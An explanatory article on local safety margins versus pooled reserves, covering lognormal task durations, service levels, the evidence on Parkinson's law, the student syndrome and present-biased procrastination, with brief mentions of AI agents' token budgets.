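# Local Safety Margins and Pooled Reserves in Projects, Inventories and AI Organizations

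## Safety margins, buffers and reserves

A safety margin, or padding, is time, stock or money held above the expected need to cover bad outcomes. Examples are the extra week when a builder expects a job to take two weeks but promises it in three, the umbrellas a shop stocks beyond an ordinary week's sales, and the computer memory a scientist requests beyond what a program normally uses. A local margin belongs to the task, shop or team that it is meant to cover. A pooled reserve is a single margin that a central office holds for many tasks or units to draw on.

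Project managers, stock planners and the people who run shared computers have to decide how much spare capacity to leave with individual units and how much to hold centrally. The decision depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how people, and lately AI systems, behave when they have spare capacity.

### One task, many possible durations

Suppose a programmer has to connect a company's billing system to a new bank. The job takes a week if everything works, but two months if the bank's documentation is wrong or the one person who understands the old system is on leave. It can't take less than zero time, but there is hardly any limit on how long it can take. The possible durations therefore cluster at the short end, with a long tail to the right.

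A common way to describe such a spread is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. This example assumes the billing job has a median of 10 working days and a standard deviation equal to its mean. (The standard deviation measures how far outcomes typically fall from the mean; strictly, it is the square root of the average squared distance.) The estimates are then as follows.

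| Estimate | Working days | Chance of finishing within it |
|---|---|---|
| Single most likely duration | 5 | 20% |
| Median, or 50% estimate | 10 | 50% |
| Mean | 14 | 66% |
| 80% estimate | 20 | 80% |
| 90% estimate | 29 | 90% |
| 95% estimate | 39 | 95% |

Someone who answers "ten days" and a colleague who answers "twenty-nine" may hold the same beliefs about the job and differ only in how often they are willing to be wrong. The last few points of certainty add the most time. Going from 80% to 90% adds nine days, and going from 90% to 95% adds another ten. At the 90% estimate, the safety margin is about 15 days above the mean, or 19 above the median. Herroelen and Leus (2000) point out in *On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling* that writers on scheduling use both starting points.

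A standard deviation as large as the mean is about average for real projects. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, report that the ratio of standard deviation to mean in the field data they used had a median of about 1 and ranged from 0.37 to above 2. The lognormal distribution also fits those data, but suspiciously many tasks are recorded as finished exactly on the estimated day. Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core*, had to allow for this and for rounding in their tests.

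There is also a reason to expect delays to be roughly lognormal. A crew that works below its planned speed loses more days on a long task than on a short one, so causes of delay tend to multiply rather than add, and the product of many random factors is roughly lognormal. Vazquez, Marasinou and colleagues (2023), in *Activity delay patterns in project networks*, tested this on 180 construction schedules with about 300,000 completed activities, of which about 100,000 ran late, by anything from days to years. The raw delays did not fit a lognormal distribution. The fit improved as the researchers corrected for each activity's planned duration, the number of activities linked to it and the words in its name, but only the model with all of these corrections passed a standard statistical test. This is decent support for the lognormal shape, but only after considerable adjustment of the data.

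Some cost overruns have heavier tails than a lognormal distribution. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) reports that overruns in IT projects follow a power law, in which extreme overruns are rare but still too common to ignore. A few extreme overruns can then dominate the standard deviation, so a planner who sizes a reserve from a sample that contains none will hold far too little.

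AI systems have similarly uncertain needs. They consume tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that its provider charges for. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 on 500 programming problems, four times each. Token use had a heavy right tail across problems. Even when the same model repeated the same problem, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases runs of the same task differed by a factor of 30. When asked to forecast their own token use, the models gave forecasts that were only loosely related to actual use and systematically too low.

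### How sure is sure enough

The service level of a margin or reserve is the probability that it turns out to be large enough. In project work this is usually called the confidence level. *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, gives the example of a completion date with a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of overrun. Its companion page, *Schedule Contingency*, defines the reserve as the gap between the date the last activity should finish and the date the program has committed to. Some organizations promise the 80% date and consider that conservative, while others settle for 65% or 55%. When the distribution has a long right tail, these lower levels give less protection than they seem to. In the billing example, the 65% date allows slightly less time than the average duration. A buffer is a gap of this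 sort that appears in the schedule as a block of time, belongs to no single task and absorbs delays.

In a warehouse, the margin is called safety stock, which is inventory held above expected demand. *Safety Stock*, from the supply chain managers' association ASCM, describes it as protection against forecast errors and swings in demand or supply. It mentions rules of thumb, such as holding two weeks' worth of goods, but advises calculating the amount from actual variability instead. This matters because safety stock covers unpredictability, which is different from the size of demand or the length of delivery times. A supplier who always takes six weeks to deliver can call for less safety stock than one who takes three weeks on average and sometimes eight.

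Stock planners also use "service level" in two senses, which the University of Iowa's *Reorder Point* distinguishes. The cycle service level is the share of ordering cycles in which the shop never runs out. The fill rate is the share of demand that the shop meets from stock. If a shop orders umbrellas monthly and can supply only 99 of the 100 demanded each month, its cycle service level is zero and its fill rate is 99%. The service level of a reserve corresponds to the cycle measure, since it measures how often the reserve fails but not by how much.

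A stated service level is only as reliable as the distribution used to calculate it. Trietsch and Baker used PERT, a scheduling method from the 1950s, to calculate due dates that a family of nine real projects should have met 90% of the time. Eight of the nine would have missed them, mainly because the original estimates were too optimistic.

The other cause was the assumption that tasks go wrong independently. Correlation measures how closely different needs rise and fall together, on a scale from -1 to 1. At 1 they move in step, at 0 they show no tendency either way, and at -1 one rises as the other falls. Trietsch and Baker model correlation between tasks by giving every task in a project its own random duration and then multiplying all of them by one factor that the whole project shares. A slow crew or an overly hopeful estimator therefore affects every task. In a second family, of five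 projects, three had total durations that the independence assumption would have put in the most extreme 1% at one end or the other. Such results are very unlikely unless something was pushing the tasks of each project in the same direction.

### Resources that vanish and resources that keep

Whether an unused margin can be saved for later depends on what it consists of. Spare days in a schedule and idle processor hours are lost if nobody uses them, while spare stock and money remain available. Xing (2026), in *AI Token Futures Market*, groups cloud computing and AI tokens with electricity as goods that nobody can store, since a provider generates each token at the moment of use. Carbon emission allowances differ because a company can keep them for later.

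Accounting rules can move a resource across that line, up to a point. Amazon Web Services rents out small virtual machines that build up credits when lightly used and spend them when busy. According to AWS's *Key concepts for burstable performance instances*, one credit provides one minute of a virtual processor at full power. The smallest machine in one current range earns 6 credits an hour. In an hour at 2% of its capacity, it spends 2.4 credits and saves 3.6. AWS caps the balance at 144 credits, a full day's earnings, and discards any excess. If the customer switches the machine off, AWS keeps the balance for seven days.

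In this way, the customer saves a claim on future processor time. The idle time itself cannot be stored, so Amazon must supply processor time when the customer uses the claim. Similarly, a team can keep an unspent budget for AI computing, but the chips it did not rent have already either served someone else or stood idle.

Aggregate accumulation is the total of unused resources that all units and the centre hold. Only resources that can be stored accumulate. A department that pads every schedule by a month may waste a lot of time, but it cannot save the unused months. If it pads every budget and is allowed to carry the surplus forward, it ends the year with unspent money.

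### Needed, requested and consumed

People use the word "reserve" for the amount needed to reach a chosen service level, the amount that units request, and the amount they consume. These amounts can differ widely. The first follows from the spread of outcomes.

The billing job has a mean duration of 14 days and needs a reserve of 15 more days for a 90% service level. The programmer may expect the manager to cut any estimate by a quarter and so ask for 40 days in all, which is a margin of 26 days above the mean. About two times in three, the job finishes within its mean and uses none of the reserve. Across all outcomes, it uses an average of about 3 of the 15 days. A well-sized reserve goes mostly unused, so low consumption alone is poor evidence of padding.

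Shared computers show the three quantities separately, because users must request resources in advance and the system logs what they use. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) describes a year at a French centre for particle physics. In the centre's main section, users' jobs reserved 69% of the available processor time and used 41%. They reserved 95% of the memory and used 50%. The logs record only each job's peak memory, so typical memory use was probably lower.

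Users request more memory than they need because the system kills any job that exceeds its allocation, while they lose little by asking for too much. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) reports the same habit on a smaller research cluster, where fewer than half of the jobs in the summer of 2025 used even 50% of what their owners had requested. Just before users submit a new job, the cluster's operators now show them how much their similar earlier jobs actually used.

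However, requests are not always too high. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) examined 7,399 jobs on a university GPU cluster in the fall of 2024. Only about 20% of the requested run times were within a factor of two of the actual ones, and 34% of jobs ran until they hit their time limit. Some users let that happen on purpose, for instance in interactive sessions. Still, many of these requests look more like guesses than careful forecasts with a cushion added.

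Better evidence of excess comes from cases where someone cut the margins and watched for failures. *Autopilot*, a 2020 paper from Google, describes software that sets resource limits for computing jobs based on their past behavior. Slack, the difference between a job's limit and its actual use, was 46% for jobs whose limits people set by hand and 23% for jobs under the software. The software also cut the number of jobs severely affected by memory shortages by a factor of ten. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but smaller margins with fewer failures suggest that much of the hand-set slack was unnecessary or in the wrong place.

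Pooling can lower the reserve needed, because units rarely all need extra at once. The French centre relies on this when it declares about 30% more memory than it owns, and it seldom runs out. Cochard and Simon attribute this to users overestimating how much memory they need and to different jobs peaking at different times. Perfect forecasts would remove the overestimates, but jobs would still peak at different times.

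Pooling can raise or lower what units request, depending on what they expect of the centre. A team can stop padding its own estimate if it trusts that the reserve will be there, but may ask for more if it regards the reserve as other people's money. Pooling can also raise or lower consumption. It does not make a late delivery arrive sooner, and a pooled reserve may be used more than the same amount held separately, because money that would have sat idle in one unit now covers a shortfall in another. But if Parkinson's law is right that work expands to fill the time available, removing the spare days from each task should reduce the days it uses.

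### Sixteen units

A simple organization makes these effects easier to calculate. It has sixteen similar units, which could be project teams, regional warehouses or AI units, meaning AI agents or teams of agents that each have their own task and their own allocation of compute or money. Each unit has an uncertain need over the coming quarter, with a standard deviation of 10. The 10 can stand for days, pallets or thousands of dollars. The expected need can be any figure, so long as it is the same for all sixteen, because a margin covers only what lies above it.

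In any quarter, each unit has a real chance of ending 10 or more above its expectation and cannot know in advance whether it will. The centre can be fairly confident that some units will run over and others under, if their problems are unrelated. If all sixteen buy from one supplier and that supplier doubles its price, they will all run over in the same quarter.

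## Does work expand to fill the time allowed?

Suppose one of the sixteen units has twelve weeks for a project that needs ten. It may finish in ten and have two weeks free for other work, or it may take all twelve even though nothing went wrong. Parkinson's law implies that it will usually take all twelve.

*Parkinson's Law*, a satirical essay in *The Economist* by the historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955), opens with the claim that work expands to fill the time available. His example is an elderly lady who takes all day to send a postcard to her niece. She spends an hour finding the card, another hunting for her spectacles and an hour and a quarter writing, while a busy man would need three minutes in all. Most of the essay concerns the growth of staff. For example, the number of Admiralty officials rose by 78% between 1914 and 1928, while the number of capital ships in commission fell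 by two thirds. Parkinson did not measure how long anyone took over a task.

### Three ways to use up spare time

The simplest way to fill an allowance is to work more slowly and deliver the same thing later. Another is to polish work that is already good enough. A worker can also finish early, spend the remaining time on email or another project, and log the whole allowance against the task.

These habits have different costs. Slow work wastes the spare time. Polish produces something, though perhaps nothing that the customer wanted. If other activity fills the remainder, the task hasn't really expanded at all, and the time may even have gone to useful work. A manager who sees only the finishing date cannot tell which of these happened. (A late start can use up an allowance too, but then the work itself need not take any longer.)

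*Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a company that offered project leaders a bonus for accurately predicting how much time their projects would use. The following year the predictions were much more accurate, but productivity had fallen. The project leaders had raised their predictions to levels they were almost certain not to exceed, then spent the surplus time on quality improvements, training, testing and documentation. The company soon dropped the bonus. The book gives no figures for this case, but polishing clearly accounts for much of the expansion. Some of the testing and documentation was probably worth having, although the company did not think it justified the lost productivity.

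### Experiments with too much time

The social psychologist Elliot Aronson became interested in Parkinson's law after spending three weeks on a lecture that needed about three hours. He and Harold Gerard published an experiment on excess time in 1966. According to TIME, one group of students had five minutes to prepare a talk about smoking and another had fifteen. All of them then did a similar task with no time limit. Students who had first been given five minutes took five minutes, while those who had been given fifteen took eight on average.

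The second task had no time allowance to fill, so the extra three minutes look like a habit, or a belief about the job, that the students carried over from the first. Aronson concluded that work that has expanded "continues to require more time". The effect is large, since eight minutes is 60% more than five. But eight is only about half of fifteen, so the students did not keep using all the time they had once been given. A talk can always be improved, so the longer preparation may have produced better talks.

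Bryan and Locke (1967) offered an explanation in the title of their paper, *Parkinson's law as a goal-setting phenomenon*. On this view, people adopt a time limit as a goal and put in roughly the effort needed to meet it, so they work slowly under a loose limit even if they don't intend to waste time. Goswami and Urminsky (2020), in *More time, more work*, list the paper among a few laboratory studies in which people took longer when they were given more time. They add that the conditions needed for this effect are not well understood.

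Broader evidence supports the idea that goals affect effort. Locke, Shaw and colleagues (1980), in *Goal Setting and Task Performance*, reviewed a decade of experiments and found that specific, challenging goals improved performance at least partly in 90% of them. They treat a deadline as closely related to a goal. In one experiment they cite, a workplace simulation, Bassett (1979) varied the time limit directly, and people worked faster under shorter limits. But a goal affects performance only if the person accepts it, so a generous limit should not slow down a worker who ignores it or has private reasons to finish early.

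All experiments that vary a time limit share a weakness, because participants may infer something about the task from the limit. Students given fifteen minutes to prepare a talk, rather than five, can reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants a fuller one. Brannon, Hershberger and Brock (1999), in *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law*, avoided this by changing what came after the task. Their students expected to judge four sets of photographs of faces. Before the third set, the researchers told some of them that the fourth was cancelled. These students spent longer on the third set than students who still expected a fourth. Two exact repetitions produced the same result, as did another study in which students processed negatively worded phrases, a task with an objective standard.

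This is the cleanest evidence that people prolong work when time becomes free, and the effect appeared four times. Still, it is hard to know which group changed its pace. Students who expected a fourth set may have hurried through the third to leave sooner. If so, students whose fourth set was cancelled had less reason to rush, and their slower pace was the normal one.

In *The Downside of Downtime* (2018), Brodsky and Amabile found in a series of experiments that people worked more slowly when they expected to sit idle after finishing. They slowed down more as the end approached, the reverse of the usual rush before a deadline. They slowed down less when they expected to be able to do something pleasant afterwards, such as browse the internet. So people seem to stretch out at least some work to avoid boredom. An employer could reduce this by giving them something different to do after an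 early finish, without changing the time limit.

The older experiments deserve some caution because well-known findings about deadlines do not always replicate. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, repeated a much-cited 2002 experiment and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance.

### A short puzzle and a long limit

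Goswami and Urminsky tested how a time limit affects work on a task where people can do little with extra time except work more slowly. They asked 116 people in a laboratory to solve the same digital jigsaw puzzle and randomly gave each person five minutes, fifteen minutes or unlimited time. Everyone received $3 regardless of speed and could leave or move on to another study as soon as they finished the puzzle.

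On average, people took 2.24 minutes under the five-minute limit, 2.75 minutes under the fifteen-minute limit and 2.23 minutes with no limit. The differences were not statistically significant. People with no limit were about as fast as those with five minutes, but they should have been the slowest if work simply expanded to fill the time available.

The pieces snapped together only where they fitted, so a finished puzzle could not be improved. The clock stopped when the last piece was in place, so the recorded time excluded anything people did afterwards. People could also leave, so they had no idle time to dread. Brodsky and Amabile's results suggest that people would stretch the work little under these conditions.

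In *Don't Fear the Meter*, the same two researchers paid workers by the minute to solve a puzzle, so workers earned more by taking longer. The limit was again five or fifteen minutes. Workers took 2.87 minutes under the short limit and 3.59 under the long one. That is 25% longer, but with only 55 workers the difference could easily be due to chance (p = .224). The result is compatible with anything from a speed-up of about half a minute to a slowdown of nearly two minutes, but not with workers using most of the ten extra minutes.

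The literal version of Parkinson's law, in which work fills all the time allowed, fails badly for these puzzles. The results don't rule out a weaker version, in which people slow down somewhat. Both experiments found a slowdown of about a quarter, but neither had enough participants to settle whether it was real.

Both experiments also compared a generous limit with a very generous one. The researchers had chosen five minutes because nearly everyone could finish in that time, and the average worker needed only about half of it. If people treat a limit as a goal, their pace should change most when a tight limit becomes comfortable, and the puzzle studies did not test that change. Jigsaws may also be a poor task for detecting changes in effort. In the 1980 review, one of the few experiments that found no effect of goals used a jigsaw puzzle, although it compared only medium, hard and very hard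 goals.

### What managers expect

People greatly overestimate how much longer others will take when given more time. Goswami and Urminsky showed the first puzzle to a separate group of people online and explained that the workers had received their time limits at random and earned a flat fee. The group could earn up to a dollar for an accurate estimate. They guessed that the average worker would take 3.49 minutes under the five-minute limit and 6.89 minutes under the fifteen-minute limit, an increase of more than three minutes, when the true increase was half a minute.

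In the version with pay by the minute, participants acting as managers chose between paying a worker a flat fee and paying for the time used. They expected the longer limit to add about seven and a half minutes, roughly ten times the actual difference, so most chose the flat fee. Among the managers who had understood that the limits were random, 72% chose it under the short limit and 93% under the long one. Chicago Booth's *Pay per Hour or Flat Rate?* reports that these misjudgements left the managers' profits 25% below their potential under the short limit and 35% below under the long one. Managers made the same mistake with proofreading, where workers can trade speed against quality.

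The University at Buffalo (2021) summarizes two reasons the researchers found for this. Managers worried that workers paid by the hour would slack off to earn more, and they also took a long limit as a sign of a big job. People gave higher estimates under a longer limit even when they knew that the limit was arbitrary and that the worker had never heard of it, so the second reason operates even without the first. In one study in *Don't Fear the Meter*, managers rated the amount of work in a task at 65.5 out of 100 when it had a random limit of fifteen minutes, and at 60.3 when the limit was five. The difference is small, but a random limit should have made no difference. Experience did not remove the bias, which the researchers also found among working managers who made estimates in a familiar setting.

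Padding could persist even in an organization whose workers never stretch their work to fill the time allowed. If a manager takes a twelve-week allowance as evidence that the job takes twelve weeks, the next plan will also allow twelve weeks, whether or not the last team needed them.

A strong belief in Parkinson's law can also push managers the other way, toward cutting every estimate they see. The chapter *Parkinson's Law Revisited* in the management book *Peopleware* criticizes managers for using the law to justify impossibly optimistic delivery dates. There is some evidence on how far managers can cut estimates before it does harm. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study by Nan and Harter (2009) of what happened when clients negotiated software teams' time estimates down. Teams whose estimates were cut by up to 20% were more productive than teams that kept their original estimates,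 but productivity tended to fall again with deeper cuts. In a separate experiment, programmers made more errors when researchers set the predicted time 40% below what the programmers' earlier work suggested.

The gain from moderate cuts is what we would expect if teams had been stretching their work to fit padded estimates. This evidence is weaker than that from a randomized experiment, because clients who bargain may differ from those who don't and may bring different projects. The 20% threshold comes from one set of projects, and there is no reason to expect the same figure elsewhere.

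### One-hour tasks that take exactly one hour

Laboratory tasks last minutes, but most tasks that people keep a margin for last hours or weeks. Some software companies record both the estimated and the actual time for each task, and at first sight their records seem to show Parkinson's law. Derek Jones has analysed them in a series of blog posts, most recently Shape of Code's *Why is actual implementation time often reported in whole hours?* (2025).

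One of the data sets contains 1,525 tasks estimated at one hour. Developers logged 44% of them at exactly one hour, 21% at a few common values below an hour, 24% at a few common values above it, and the rest at less common times. Software work is unpredictable, so it would be surprising if nearly half of these tasks had taken exactly an hour.

A task can end up in that 44% in at least three ways. One developer takes 52 minutes and rounds up to an hour. Another sees after 50 minutes that the job is running late and hurries to finish on the hour. A third has working code after 40 minutes and tidies it until the hour is over. Work expanded only in the third case, but the log entry is the same for all three.

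Rounding is common. For tasks with estimates of a few hours, about 90% of logged times fall on a quarter-hour mark. If developers logged exact times and finished at random times, only about 7% would. Rounding alone could therefore produce a large peak at one hour.

An analyst can't separate stretching from striving by looking for missing tasks around the peak, because the records don't show how long the tasks would have taken if nobody had made an estimate. Stretching should remove tasks from just below the hour and striving should remove them from just above it, but rounding also moves tasks to the peak from both sides. Statistical models of hidden earliness, in which people finish work early but report it at the due date, have the same difficulty. A model can fit the peak well without showing what anyone did in the last twenty minutes.

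Clock times are slightly more informative than durations. In another collection, which records more than 200,000 work periods, developers stopped exactly on the hour about one time in 40, compared with the one in 60 expected by chance. Stretching or striving may explain some of the excess. Jones points out that meetings have the same effect, since people stop work when a meeting begins. Some projects have peaks in stopping times a few minutes before the hour. Jones suspects that developers sometimes stretch, sometimes strive and sometimes ignore the clock, but has not found a way to use estimates and actual times to tell which they are doing.

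The records do rule out the strongest form of the law, that work always expands to fill the time allowed. Developers logged at least 21% of the one-hour tasks as taking less than an hour. Even if they stretched every task logged at exactly one hour, they still finished a good number early and reported it.

### How much of the spare time disappears

In each experiment that reports times, one group had ten minutes more than another, so the experiments can be compared by how much of the extra time people used.

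| Task | Extra time taken | Extra time that others expected |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, flat fee (Goswami and Urminsky) | 0.5 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Jigsaw, paid by the minute (*Don't Fear the Meter*) | 0.7 minutes | about 7.5 minutes |
| Preparing a talk, after an earlier task with a limit (TIME) | about 3 minutes | not measured |

People used about 5% to 7% of the extra time on the puzzles, and possibly none, since neither difference was statistically significant. They used about 30% on the talk. Much of this gap is probably because a puzzle has a fixed end point, while the speaker decides when a talk is good enough. Reports, designs and most computer programs are more like the talk. Work should expand most often in open-ended tasks like these, especially when finishing early brings only idle time.

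In the billing job from the previous section, the 90% estimate included a margin of 15 days above the mean. If the programmer used 5% to 7% of that margin without needing it, the loss would be about one day. At 30%, it would be four or five days. In either case, most of the margin would remain unused if nothing went wrong, whereas the law says the work would fill all of it. These figures are only illustrations, because there is little reason to assume that proportions measured over a few minutes also apply over several weeks. A project team has more chances to polish and more competing work than a student in a laboratory, and it may also have a manager who asks why the job isn't finished.

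A convincing test would randomly assign different time allowances to similar projects and record when each product first met its specification, when the team handed it over and what the team did in between. Outside reviewers would then judge whether the extra time improved the product. Neither the laboratory experiments nor the software records contain this information for tasks that last weeks, so how much work expands in ordinary projects remains unknown.

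## Late starts and the student syndrome

The programmer with the billing job can lose the margin by starting late, even without working slowly. If 29 days seems like plenty, the programmer may not open the bank's documentation until two weeks remain. Project managers use the term "student syndrome" for starting a task late because its deadline seems far off.

The term "student syndrome" comes from *Critical Chain* (Goldratt, 1997), a novel set in a business school. A class of working managers protests that two weeks is too short for an assignment and gets the deadline postponed. One of them bets that nobody started right away after the postponement, and the others agree. Another adds that people find out whether a task has a problem only after they start it, and by then they have wasted the safety margin.

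Slow work also uses up a margin, but a slow worker finds problems earlier than a late starter. Suppose a task needs five days of work and has an allowance of ten. Halfway through the work, a problem appears that takes two days to fix.

| Way of working | Finish if nothing goes wrong | Problem appears | Finish with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at once, at full speed | Day 5 | Day 2.5 | Day 7 |
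| Starts at once, at half speed until a problem appears | Day 10 | Day 5 | Day 9.5 |
| Starts after five days, at full speed | Day 10 | Day 7.5 | Day 12 |

If nothing goes wrong, both workers finish on day ten. If something does, the slow worker can speed up on day five and still finish on time, but the late starter is already working at full speed and has no spare days, so the task is two days late.

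If the programmer in the billing job starts with only 14 of the 29 days left, the chance of finishing on time falls from 90% to 66%.

### Why people put things off

Economists often explain this sort of delay by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. A person with this bias judges a plan in period t by

U(t) = u(t) + β × [u(t+1) + u(t+2) + … + u(T)], with β between 0 and 1.

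Here u is how pleasant or unpleasant each period is, and T is the last period. Unpleasant work counts in full today, but only a fraction β of it counts if it comes later. (The full model also includes ordinary discounting of the future, which matters little over a few weeks.)

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin describe someone who must write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so the enjoyment lost rises from 3 to 5, 8 and then 13. The benefit of the report is the same whenever it is written, and β is one half.

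| Saturday | Cost of writing today | Cost of writing next Saturday, as felt today | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 2.5 | Wait |
| Second | 5 | 4 | Wait |
| Third | 8 | 6.5 | Wait |
| Fourth | 13 | – | Write |

The person misses the best film. If asked a week before the first Saturday, the same person would have chosen that day, because all four costs would have been in the future and β would have shrunk them equally.

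These are the decisions of a naive person, who believes each week that next week will be different. A sophisticated person has the same bias but foresees it. On the first Saturday, this person still waits, correctly expecting to write the report a week later. On the second, they realize that waiting again would mean writing it on the fourth, at a felt cost of 6.5, so they write it immediately at a cost of 5. Foresight therefore limits the delay to one week.

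Even a mild bias can cause long delays. Suppose a task would take 100 units of effort today and 5% more with each day of delay, the deadline is ten days away, and β is 0.9. A naive person compares 100 with 0.9 × 105, or 94.5, and decides to do the task tomorrow. The next day, the person compares 105 with about 99 and puts it off again. This continues until the deadline, when the task takes 163 units. With a deadline five days away, it would have taken 128, so a longer allowance makes this person worse off. A sophisticated person with ten days would delay by one day, and the task would take 105 units.

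Foresight can also make people start too soon. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student would get the best balance of quality and effort by writing a paper on Saturday. But the student expects to put it off until Sunday, and so writes a worse paper on Friday night.

### Do earlier deadlines help?

Someone who foresees a delay may want an early deadline, even with a penalty attached, while a naive person sees no reason to ask for one. Herweg and Müller (2008), in *Performance of Procrastinators*, provide a theoretical case for granting it. In their model with two tasks, an interim deadline for one task leads present-biased people to spread their effort better and perform better overall.

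For two decades, the best-known evidence came from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). It reported an experiment in which 60 people had three weeks to find errors in three dull texts. People with weekly deadlines supposedly found the most errors, followed by those who set their own deadlines, then those with a single deadline at the end. This seemed to show that people know they procrastinate but don't set themselves good enough deadlines.

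The paper no longer counts as evidence. *Psychological Science* retracted it on 2 September 2026, after Wertenbroch requested a retraction in July (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*). The researchers who write the blog Data Colada had examined the original data and concluded that they were "severely tampered with or fabricated" (Poets&Quants, *Data Colada Accuses Duke's Dan Ariely of Tampering With Data*, 2026). Participants' ratings of how much they liked the task had almost no relationship to how interesting they found it. Their estimates of the time they had spent were round numbers hardly more often than chance would produce, although people normally round such estimates. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged serious anomalies but said that the surviving records were not sufficient to answer the questions raised.

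Hyndman and Bisin's replication, mentioned in the previous section, prompted this scrutiny. They recruited 124 people and doubled the original rates, paying 20 cents for each error found and deducting $2 for each day late. About nine in ten of those who could set their own deadlines did so, spreading them over the three weeks. Yet the three groups did not differ significantly in errors found, lateness or pay. Many people never handed in their work, and even the group with weekly deadlines submitted only 52% of its tasks. The study was large enough to detect effects of the size originally reported, though it could have missed a small benefit. An earlier run with 120 people gave nearly the same results.

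So people wanted deadlines that did not help them. The same two economists had found this before in an experiment with students at New York University. In *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2020) asked the students to alphabetize lists of 150 or 200 words in their own time. Some had one week to sort one list for $20, and others had two weeks to sort three lists for $15 a list. Work that missed its deadline earned nothing.

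Of the students who had one list and could set themselves an earlier deadline, 31% did so. Among those with three lists, between 33% and 62% set an earlier deadline for the first list, depending on the session. Students with three lists completed 47% of the lists when they had no intermediate deadlines, 41% when the deadlines were evenly spaced, and 37% when they could choose their own. Only the difference between 47% and 37% was statistically significant. Students with one list did somewhat better when they could choose a deadline, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

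The experiment also shows how a late start can hurt when a task proves harder than expected. The software rejected any list containing a mistake without showing where the mistake was. Fewer than two in five of the students who tried succeeded at the first attempt. Those who began a few hours before a deadline had less than a 50% chance of finishing, compared with 70% or more for those who began at least a week ahead. Early starters may have been more diligent, so starting late may not explain the whole gap. Students had expected to do far better, on average putting their chance of finishing all three lists at between 83% and 90%. Failure also discouraged students from continuing, and 92% of those who gave up on the first list never attempted the second.

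Bisin and Hyndman used survey answers to predict which students would want a deadline, and treated these students as present-biased. They finished later than the other students when they had one list, but not when they had three. Bisin and Hyndman suggest that a series of similar tasks prompts people to plan and control themselves. If so, a clerk who handles a steady run of invoices may be less prone to the student syndrome than someone with a single report due next month. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because the classification is indirect and only 26 students with a single list counted as present-biased.

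Hyndman and Bisin describe an experiment with a longer task in which intermediate deadlines also failed to help. In it, Burger and colleagues (2011) offered students $95 to study for 75 hours in a set location over five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could arrange the hours freely, but only about 40% did when they had to meet weekly targets.

### A project spread over three weeks

Late starts should matter most in projects that need effort on several occasions. Akin and Yavaş (2023), in *Elicited Time Preferences and Behavior in Long-Run Projects*, asked 84 people at a Turkish university to spend two hours filling in surveys. Participants could divide the time among three weekly sessions of up to 90 minutes each, and received a fixed payment only if they completed the two hours. The researchers asked them several times how they planned to divide the work.

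Of the 64 people who finished, 43 worked over five minutes less in at least one session than they had planned a week earlier, as present bias predicts. On average, they planned 54 minutes for the first session and did 48, then planned 51 for the second and did 38. They also seemed naive about this bias. When the researchers asked how they would divide the time if they did it again, they gave even more ambitious plans, and only three said they would commit to finishing in the first two sessions. The question was hypothetical, so their answers are weaker evidence than a real choice would be.

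But although these people fell behind ambitious plans, most did not leave the work until the end. The average time fell from 48 minutes in the first session to 34 in the last, and more people did most of their work in the first session than in the last. They may have started early partly because everyone had to come to the laboratory each week anyway, which removed much of the trouble of getting started. The 20 people who dropped out, most of whom never attended a work session, may also have included the worst procrastinators.

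### When it makes sense to wait

A late start can be a sensible choice rather than a failure of self-control. If the programmer has two five-day jobs, one due on Friday and the other with a ten-day allowance, it makes sense to do the urgent one first and start the other next Monday. The programmer has then used the second job's margin to meet the Friday deadline, which leaves no margin if the second job overruns.

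People can also learn useful information by waiting. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the customer will cancel the five-day task on day five. Someone who starts at once will have done five days of work for nothing if that happens, so starting early wastes one day of work on average. If there is also a one in five chance of the two-day problem, someone who waits until day five will finish two days late in 16% of cases, an average delay of about a third of a day. Waiting is then better unless a day's delay is worse than about three days of wasted work.

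Bisin and Hyndman point out that doing a task is more burdensome on some days than on others, so even a person without present bias will wait for a day when the burden is low. An earlier deadline leaves fewer days to choose from, which may be one reason why deadlines did not help their students. It is also hard to infer present bias from completion dates alone, because patient and impatient people both wait for a good day and differ only in how good it has to be.

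Broken plans are more informative, but also ambiguous. In Akin and Yavaş's experiment, 32 of the 64 finishers worked more than planned in at least one session, as one would expect if people were adjusting to busy and quiet weeks. But such random changes should roughly cancel out, and on average people did less than planned. Present bias would explain the shortfall, but so would optimism about how much free time they would have the following week. The students' demand for deadlines is harder to explain as sensible waiting, since someone who expects to choose the best moment gains nothing by giving up options.

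### Evidence from workplaces

Nearly all of these experiments used students, who may be unusually prone to delay. Bisin and Hyndman cite an estimate that 80% to 95% of college students regularly procrastinate on academic work. Employees usually have managers who ask about progress and colleagues waiting for the result.

There is little direct evidence about when employees start their tasks. In Goldratt's novel, a manager reports that almost a third of the steps in the company's projects took 10% to 20% longer than estimated, and the class blames late starts. These figures are fictional, so they are not evidence. Even in the novel, another manager objects that many of the late steps came from a department that had been under constant pressure for years and had no time to waste.

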